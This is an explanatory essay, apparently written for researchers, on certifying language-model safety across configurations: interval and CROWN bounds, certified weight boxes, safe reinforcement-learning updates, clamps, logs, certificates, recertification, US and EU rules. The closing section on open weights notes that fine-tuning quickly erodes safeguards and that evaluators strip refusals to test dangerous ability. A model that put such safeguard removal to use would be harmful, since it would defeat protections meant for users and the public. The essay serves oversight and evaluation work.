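Interval bounds are always valid, but they can be much too wide. Suppose the network has a skip connection, so it computes h = w₁x and outputs h − w₂h. With the same box, the output is h(1 − w₂), which again lies between 0.64 and 1.44. Interval arithmetic treats the two uses of h as unrelated. It subtracts the largest possible w₂h, 1.44, from the smallest possible h, 1.6, and gets a lower limit of 0.16, which is too low to certify the network even though it always passes.

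Linear bounds reduce this error. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in the proof checker Lean, uses interval propagation as a fast baseline and CROWN for tighter results. CROWN encloses each output between two linear functions, which preserves some information about which quantities depend on each other. It normally treats the weights as fixed, but *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends it to weights that lie in intervals. This is harder because a weight whose interval includes zero could have either sign, and the sign determines whether the algorithm carries the upper or the lower bound backwards.

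An exact method would avoid false alarms, but Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows why none is likely to work in general. With fixed weights, a ReLU network is a piecewise linear function of its input, and existing exact verifiers depend on this. When the weights vary too, unknown weights multiply unknown activations and the equations become polynomial, so these verifiers cannot simply treat the weights as extra variables. Wurm proves that checking safety over a box of weights is then complete for the class ∀ℝ, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a combination of polynomial equations and inequalities holds for all real values of its variables. It remains this hard even when the boxes are very narrow.

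The theorem describes the hardest cases, in which many weights vary separately, so it does not show how hard it is to check a single mixing weight. Steering is easier to check in this respect, because α changes only the input to the later layers, not their weights.

### Locally invariant domains

So far the box was given in advance. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest box that they can certify. They start from a trained model with weights θ and define a locally invariant domain as a connected region T of weights that contains θ and satisfies

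average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ τ for every θ′ in T.

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and φ is a score for which lower is better. In the experiments φ is one minus the accuracy, so its average is the error rate. Such a region is a connected part of the safe region, defined by weights instead of dial settings. The single point θ is such a region if the model is within tolerance, but it leaves no room to change the weights.

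In the two-weight example, the largest safe box centred on (1, 0.5) runs from 0.71 to 1.29 for w₁ and from 0.35 to 0.65 for w₂. Its worst corner gives an output of exactly 0.5. With millions of weights, nobody can solve for the box directly, so the researchers use a primal-dual search. It looks for the box T that maximises

size(T) + ν × (τ − B(T)),

where B(T) is the interval bound on the average of φ and ν is a penalty of zero or more. The search alternates between two steps:

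1. If the bound exceeds the tolerance, increase ν. If there is room to spare, reduce it.
2. Move the sides of the box slightly in the direction that raises the total.

The box grows when ν is small, and the penalty shrinks it when the bound is too high. Accuracy changes in steps and has no useful slope, so the search uses the probability the model gives to the right answer instead. A final calculation with the real accuracy certifies the finished box.

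The largest box is not always the most useful. The search tends to gain volume by widening the ranges of weights that barely affect the output, while hardly widening those of the important ones. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that left the most room to learn a new task had appeared early. The researchers therefore save several boxes during the search.

#### Updating a model inside the box

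Once the box exists, a developer can retrain the model with any method and any data. After each training step, the developer projects the weights back into the box by moving any weight outside its interval to the nearest end. In the two-weight example, if a step produces (0.6, 0.7), projection changes it to (0.71, 0.65). The weights (0.6, 0.7) would also have been safe, with an output of 0.84, but they lie outside the box. To protect several earlier tasks, the developer keeps the weights inside every task's box.

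A developer can therefore release new mixtures or fine-tuned versions of an adjustable model without a new safety test, as long as their weights lie in the box. The certificate covers only the property that φ measures, on the distribution of examples the evaluator used.

#### The correction for finite samples

The evaluator has only N examples, and the average over them can be lower than the true average by chance. For a score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient margin:

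bound on the sample ≤ τ − √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

With δ = 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 1.2 for 10,000. If the tolerance is 5%, the bound on the sample must therefore be at most 1.1% with 1,000 examples or 3.8% with 10,000.

One test covers every set of weights in the box, so the evaluator does not have to divide δ among them. This works because the evaluator averages the worst cases that interval propagation has already found for each example. But the calculation assumes that the box was fixed before the examples were drawn. A search can fit the box to the examples it uses, so the evaluator should certify the finished box on new ones. If the developer will choose among several saved boxes, the evaluator also has to correct for their number.

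### Experiments with certified boxes

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested the method on Split-MNIST, in which a model learns to recognise handwritten digits two at a time, and ordinary training on new digits makes it forget the old ones. They used a small network with two convolutional layers and one final layer, and certified all of its weights. On the hardest version of the task, where the model must choose among all the digits seen so far, the method was competitive with standard ways of reducing forgetting. It also guaranteed a minimum accuracy under any later training. Learning two tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training. Finding the box took 13 of those 43 seconds.

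When the researchers had no advance information about the second task, the box left so little useful freedom that accuracy on that task was only 20%. Using a sample of the task's data to choose which 82.5% of the weights to freeze raised accuracy to 73%, though it varied widely between runs.

Split-CIFAR10, a similar test with photographs, used a larger network, ResNet18. The researchers trained the whole network on the first task, then certified and updated only its final classifier. The model was consistently more accurate than the alternatives at separating animals from vehicles in successive sets of photographs. Its guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy the alternatives achieved in practice, but the guarantee still has value because the alternatives offer a weaker one or none.

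The tests on language were closer to a safety application. The researchers took text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, from five models by companies including OpenAI and Voyage. They trained one final layer to detect hate speech in one dataset, certified a box for that layer, and then updated the layer on five other datasets. They did the same with a classifier of positive, neutral and negative reviews, trained in English and updated on other languages. Both tests gave useful lower limits on accuracy on the original task. Accuracy on the new tasks sometimes fell slightly, but several models matched or beat an uncertified baseline. The language models that produced the embeddings stayed frozen, so these results certify only the small classifier.

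### SafeAdapt

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) extends the method to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. An agent's behaviour determines which situations it meets, so a fixed sample of situations may not represent what an updated agent will face. The paper instead lists every situation in which at least one action is unsafe, and requires the agent to choose a safe action in all of them. Because the list is complete, the guarantee involves no sampling error.

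The search needs a smooth measure of safety, so it uses the total probability that the agent gives to safe actions. If M is the largest number of safe actions in any listed situation, a total above

M/(1 + M)

is enough. With three safe moves and one unsafe one, the threshold is 75%. Above it, at least one safe move must have a probability of more than 25% and the unsafe one must have less, so the agent's most probable move is safe. The condition is stricter than necessary. An agent with one safe action at 25% and four unsafe ones at 18.75% would also choose safely, but its total is far below the threshold of 50%.

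The researchers tried this on Frozen Lake, a small grid in which the agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. After training on one layout, the agent had to learn another. The table shows averages over ten runs. EWC is a standard method that discourages changes to important weights but doesn't prevent them.

| Method of updating | Dangerous squares handled safely, old layout | Safe episodes, old layout | Success on new layout |
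|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without restrictions, the agent still chose safely on 88% of the dangerous squares but fell into a hole in nine runs out of ten, because one bad choice on its usual route was enough to make it fall. SafeAdapt kept its perfect record on layouts up to eight squares wide, though its performance on the new task dropped modestly at that size.

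The guarantee holds only if the list of situations is finite, each situation has at least one safe action, the original agent already passes, and the agent always takes its most probable action. A language model sampled at a temperature above zero does not meet the last condition.

### Why the bounds loosen with depth

A deeper network gives interval errors more chances to build up. Continue the skip-connection example by adding layers of the same kind, each with its own weight between 0.4 and 0.6:

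| Skip layers | True range of the output | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 to 1.44 | 0.16 to 1.76 |
| 2 | 0.26 to 0.86 | −0.90 to 1.70 |
| 3 | 0.10 to 0.52 | −1.91 to 2.23 |

The true range shrinks with each layer while the calculated range grows. By the third layer, the calculated range is ten times too wide. Language models have dozens of layers with skip connections.

Uncertainty in an early weight passes through every later layer, so early weights widen the final bound the most. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect their search to give early layers very narrow intervals as a result. In a deep enough network, those layers become effectively frozen, and only the last few can change. Anisimov and colleagues also warn that their certified regions may become too conservative in larger networks.

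### From classifiers to a large generative model

A classifier gives one answer, but a chatbot's reply may contain hundreds of tokens, and each one affects those that follow. Suppose a calculation showed that no configuration in some range could change any token's score by more than ε. At a temperature of 1, without top-p or top-k, each token's probability could then grow by a factor of at most e^{2ε}. For replies of up to n tokens, the risk could grow by a factor of at most

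e^{2εn}.

With n = 500, guaranteeing that a 3% risk stays below 5% requires an ε of about 0.0005, whereas the scores for "Sorry" and "Sure" in the earlier example differed by 2. If 4,096 activations with an average size of 1 feed into each score, every weight in the final layer would have to stay within about one ten-millionth of its original value. This calculation assumes the worst possible change at every token, so better methods may improve on it, but interval bounds for the earlier layers would make the problem harder.

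Defining failure is another obstacle. A classifier's test examples come with correct labels, so the evaluator can calculate the worst case from the scores, but a chatbot's reply usually needs another model to judge it. To bound the risk from the weights alone, the evaluator would have to propagate the intervals through every possible reply and the judging model's assessment of it.

If safety depended on a small, known group of weights, a developer could freeze those and let the rest vary. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) compared four methods for finding such groups, using ten datasets and four families of language models. The groups they found overlapped only slightly to moderately, and the overlap dropped significantly when the researchers refined the groups using harmless requests. Current methods therefore don't give a developer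 a reliable list of weights to freeze.

The method is more practical for the filters that screen a chatbot's messages. Such a filter can use a frozen language model with one adjustable layer on top, as in the hate-speech experiment. A developer could certify a box for that layer and then mix or retrain its weights anywhere inside the box, with a guaranteed limit on the filter's average error rate.

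## Keeping a deployed model inside what was certified

A certificate covers only the configurations named in it, so whoever runs the model has to keep it within them. Removing a setting often takes less work than testing it. If the developer fixes the example assistant's temperature at one value, the grid shrinks from 1,250 configurations to 250. With the tolerance and error probability both at 5%, each configuration then needs 167 clean outputs instead of 198, and the total falls from 247,500 to 41,750. The number of outputs needed to certify the continuous range with L = 0.2 falls from 416,250 to 70,000.

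### How Anthropic removed its sampling settings

Anthropic removed control over its models' sampling parameters in two steps. According to its *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Opus 4.1 stopped accepting requests that set both temperature and top-p in August 2025. The same rule applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 that autumn. The second step came with Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, that model and later Opus models return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value.

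The guide gives no reason for Anthropic's change. It recommends prompting to guide the model's behaviour, and adds that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also rejects temperature and top-p, so the code behind *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) leaves both out.

Some properties are easier to guarantee when a model has fewer possible configurations. Anthropic adds an imperceptible watermark to its models' text so that a detector can recognise the text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that six older models may not reliably carry the watermark at non-default sampling values. It lists no exception of this kind for Opus 4.7 and its successors, whose users cannot choose non-default values.

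Removing a dial fixes its value only until the provider changes the default. In May 2025, Anthropic lowered the default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models, to improve answers and reduce tool errors. In the earlier example with three possible openings, at a temperature of 0.3, "Sure" has a 0.1% chance under the old default and none under the new one. The default reasoning effort also changed, from high on Claude Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. "Default settings" therefore doesn't adequately describe a configuration.

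Removing the temperature setting may also leave operators relying on a control that is harder to test. An operator who used a low temperature to get consistent replies now has to ask for consistency in the system prompt.

### What evaluators lose

Evaluators who stop testing only at a temperature of 0 lose less than it may seem. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, summarises Miller's statistical argument against the practice. Suppose the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At a temperature of 1, repeating each question enough times leaves only the variance between questions, which is 1/12. At a temperature of 0, every question scores either 0 or 1, so the variance is 1/4 and repetition does not reduce it. Testing at 0 can also shift the average score, in one case from 2/3 to 3/4.

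Setting the temperature to 0 did not make hosted models repeatable either. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change how the hardware rounds its arithmetic. *GYROval* reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different replies. When the company used software whose arithmetic does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical. People who run a model themselves can also use such software, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%.

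Losing control over comparisons is more serious. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) ran its local models at a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed, but had to use the provider's sampling for Claude Opus 5. Any difference between the local models and Claude could therefore come partly from the sampling. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) repeated its tests of two Gemini 3 models at a temperature of 1.0, but Google had withdrawn one of them, so the repeat used its successor. That comparison therefore reflects both a change of temperature and a change of model.

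Evaluators also can no longer raise the temperature to make rare failures more common and easier to find, or check whether a failure depends on temperature. Knowing whether it does matters much less if customers can't change the temperature either.

### Clamps and menus

A developer who keeps a dial can clamp it to the certified interval. If the certificate covers steering strengths from 0 to 0.4, the server replaces a requested strength α with

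min(max(α, 0), 0.4).

A request for 0.9 then runs at 0.4. The clamp has to act after every other piece of software that could change the value.

Clamping each setting separately works only if every combination the clamps allow is certified. Suppose the evaluator has certified strengths up to 1 at temperatures up to 0.5, but only up to 0.4 at higher temperatures. Clamping both settings to the range from 0 to 1 would allow a strength of 1 at a temperature of 1, an uncertified combination. The server has to set the cap on strength according to the temperature.

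Clamping also changes how often the model runs at each setting. If 20% of requests are for strengths above the 0.4 limit, they will all run at exactly 0.4, so the evaluator should test that value separately.

A fixed menu of settings avoids the problem of values between the tested ones. The developer might offer two mixing weights, three steering strengths, one temperature and the ten system prompts, which makes 60 configurations. Certifying each one takes 139 clean outputs, or 8,340 in total, and requires no assumption about how fast risk can change between settings. Users lose fine control, though many may not miss it.

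A menu of settings can exclude combinations as well as individual values. Claude Opus 5 has five effort levels, but users can turn off thinking only at the lowest three, so eight of the ten combinations are available. On Opus 5.5, thinking is always on. But the name of each setting has to keep its meaning. Anthropic changed the number of tokens associated with each effort level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and advises developers to test the levels again rather than reuse their old setting.

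#### Rejecting a setting or ignoring it

When software silently drops an unsupported setting instead of returning an error, the caller does not learn that the setting was unavailable, and the record of the call is false. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on a graduate economics exam, set the temperature to 0 on every call. OpenAI's reasoning models do not support that setting, and a direct request would have returned an error, but the gateway that forwarded the calls removed the setting and the models used their defaults. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, likewise ignores the sampling values that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer accepts.

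Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter also ignored one of its two effort settings for newer Claude models. When OpenRouter began applying it, a program that was already sending that setting could have changed configuration without any edit to its code.

### Prompts, logs and checks

Developers can manage system prompts like code, numbering each version and requiring a review and a fresh evaluation before release. The server can then calculate a fingerprint of the prompt, a short code that changes if any character does, and refuse to run a prompt whose fingerprint is not on the approved list. It should check the complete text just before the model receives it, because a check on a stored copy could miss a change made upstream of the bot, like the one that caused the fault in Grok's instructions.

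As a related safeguard, when a request to Claude Opus 5.5 includes the model's earlier reasoning, the API checks whether the system prompt, the tools or any earlier message has changed since the model produced it. This can catch an edit made mid-conversation, but it does not show that anyone reviewed the original prompt. Developers can also add new system instructions partway through, and these need the same review.

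Each output should carry a record of its configuration. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) gives a good example from research, with a separate record for each reply that includes the request's settings, the raw output and the token counts. Each record also includes the order in which the software applies temperature and cuts off unlikely tokens, because this order affects where risk jumps when top-p is in use. For a deployed model, the log must include both the requested and the served values, because gateways and clamps can make them differ.

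The record should also include the equipment used to run the model. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model varied by up to 9% with the number and type of graphics processors and the batch size, even though the model always chose the most probable token.

Logs contain what the software recorded, which may not be what the model did, so outsiders in particular need a way to check the model's behaviour. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that during the complaints about Claude in spring 2026, some users suspected Anthropic of scaling back Opus 4.6 to free computing power for other projects. The company denied that its changes had that purpose.

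One simple check is to send the same 1,000 test prompts every day. If the certified assistant fails 1% of the time, it will fail about ten of them a day. An alarm set at 19 failures would go off by chance about once in five months, and would have about a 99% chance of catching a rise in the failure rate to 3% on the first day.

A test unrelated to safety can also reveal a change of model. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave models long strings of identical items and found the length beyond which each usually miscounted. Five repeat measurements on each of nine models without temperature control had standard deviations of only 0.7% to 6%, and the limit and the pattern of wrong answers together identified the model being served. A single measurement can still be 20% to 30% off, so a surprising result calls for a second one. The test may not detect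 a small change in steering strength that doesn't affect counting.

### What a certificate has to state

A certificate for the 60-configuration menu might contain the following:

| Item | Entry for the example assistant |
|---|---|
| Weights | Fingerprints of both parents, the merging method, and mixing weights of 0 and 0.3 |
| Steering | The vector and its length, the layer and tokens it affects, and strengths of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 |
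| System prompts | Fingerprints of the ten approved texts |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, with top-p and top-k off |
| Serving | Software release, numerical precision, and number and type of processors |
| Test prompts | 139 prompts, with their source, date and method of selection |
| Failure | The judge model, its exact prompt and its settings |
| Claim | Risk of at most 5% in every listed configuration, with 95% confidence |
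| Ends when | Any entry above changes, or requests no longer resemble the test prompts |

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, are unusually explicit about these conditions. They certify a safety judge, which labels replies as safe or unsafe, rather than the model that writes them. Their certificate bounds the judge's error rate on the output of one fixed generator. The generator's weights, decoding procedure, system prompt and prompt distribution must stay the same between certification and deployment, and a change that alters the certified distribution requires a new calculation. A user who turns up the generator's steering strength can therefore invalidate the certificate without changing the judge, because the generator then produces different replies.

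The developer can freeze the first three of those conditions, but the fourth, the prompts, depends on what people ask. The only way to tell whether it still holds is to regularly compare recent requests with the test prompts.

Their limit depends on how simple the judge's fine-tuning is. If the judge is wrong on a share R̂ of n examples, its true error rate R satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

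kl(R̂, R) ≤ [b ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)]/n.

Here b is the number of bits needed to describe the changes that fine-tuning made, plus a small overhead. The function kl(a, r) = a ln(a/r) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − r)) measures how far apart the error rates a and r are. Lamb and colleagues shortened one such description from 576 bits to 80 by storing a single scale for the whole network instead of one per layer. With 792 examples, an error rate of 10% and δ = 5%, the shorter description lowers the limit on R from about 59% to 27%.

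The same examples can serve for training and certification, which helps when labelled data are scarce. The developer can even choose among K versions of the judge after seeing the results, by adding log₂ K bits, rounded up, to the description. For 1,250 versions that is 11 bits, about the same penalty as a Bonferroni correction for 1,250 candidates.

On the largest dataset, with about 300,000 examples, the limits on the error rates of the most compressed judges were 17% to 23%. The penalty for complexity is tiny with so much data, so these figures mostly reflect how often the judges were wrong. A judge either detects a real failure or gets it wrong, so the true failure rate is at most the detected rate plus the judge's error rate. A certificate based on a limit of 5% for detected failures and 17% for the judge's errors would therefore guarantee only that the true failure rate is at most 22%.

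### Recertifying after a change

After a small change, the evaluator may need to test only the configurations it affects. If the developer rewrites one of the ten system prompts, only six of the 60 configurations are new. The evaluator needs new test prompts for those six, because the developer may have rewritten the system prompt in response to the old results.

Repeated certification uses up the error budget, however. If each of ten successive certificates has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 50%. One remedy is to give certificate number k an error probability of

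δ/(k(k + 1)).

These shares never total more than δ, however many revisions follow. The tenth certificate gets 0.05/110, or about 0.045%, so each of the six new configurations needs 185 clean outputs instead of 94.

Changes to the serving software affect every configuration at once. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* needed a later software release for some newer models, and reran the temperature test on that release for two of its earlier models. An evaluator could use a partial rerun like this to look for differences between releases, but finding none in two configurations would not renew the certificate for the other 58.

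Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that completely re-evaluating a model after its weights change is often impractical because it takes too much computation or time, or because the original data are no longer available. Projecting weight updates into a certified box avoids complete re-evaluation, but only for models small enough to certify this way.

### Planned changes under US and EU rules

Regulators can also permit a range of changes in advance. In the US, the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes in it without a new application. Under FDA guidance reissued in August 2025, the plan should describe the changes, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their impact. The FDA recommends including only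 a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify.

In the impact assessment, a maker must consider how one change affects another and what all of them do together. But the FDA mainly authorises a method for testing future versions. Its guidance does not require test results for every combination of changes, or a bound on risk over a continuous range. A maker could include a clamped steering range in a plan and support it with a certificate, but the guidance does not require one.

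The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Once those rules apply, a substantial modification will require a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial. The documentation must describe those changes and how the provider will keep the system compliant, but the Act does not specify how much of a planned range of changes the provider must test.

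General-purpose models have a different threshold. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. Merging weights, adding a steering vector or rewriting a system prompt takes almost no compute, so it stays below this threshold however much it changes behaviour. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the most advanced models should test them with the prompting and tools that realistic attackers and customers would use. This comes closer to testing several configurations, but the code does not provide for certifying a defined configuration space.

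### Models with open weights

Clamps, menus, prompt checks and logs are part of the software around a model, so someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without them. They can also train it further, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite research in which further training quickly eroded safeguards, even when the users meant no harm. Defences meant to prevent this have failed against more sophisticated attackers. A certified box protects only people who choose to project their updates into it.

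A certificate for an open model can still be true and useful. If a hospital runs the model on its own servers, in a listed configuration and for the kind of requests that the evaluator tested, the certified limit applies. The hospital can restrict the model's settings itself and keep its own logs. However, the certificate is no evidence of how other people will run the same weights.

For those other uses, the evaluator can try to make the model dangerous and report the result along with the effort it took. Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes the model on 100 harmful examples, and the altered model complies with 100 of 400 new harmful requests. With 95% confidence, the altered model's risk on such requests is at least about 21%, so the worst configuration anyone can reach is at least that risky. Someone with more skill or computing power may find a worse one, so even a long series of failed attempts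 would not give an upper limit on the risk.

Refusal rates are weak evidence that an open model is safe, since its users can remove the refusals. Evaluators learn more by removing them first and then testing whether the model can carry out a dangerous task at all. A model that still fails after serious attempts to draw out the ability is probably less dangerous, though better methods may succeed later. A developer can switch off a bad setting on its own servers but cannot recall weights that people have copied, so it needs these results before release.
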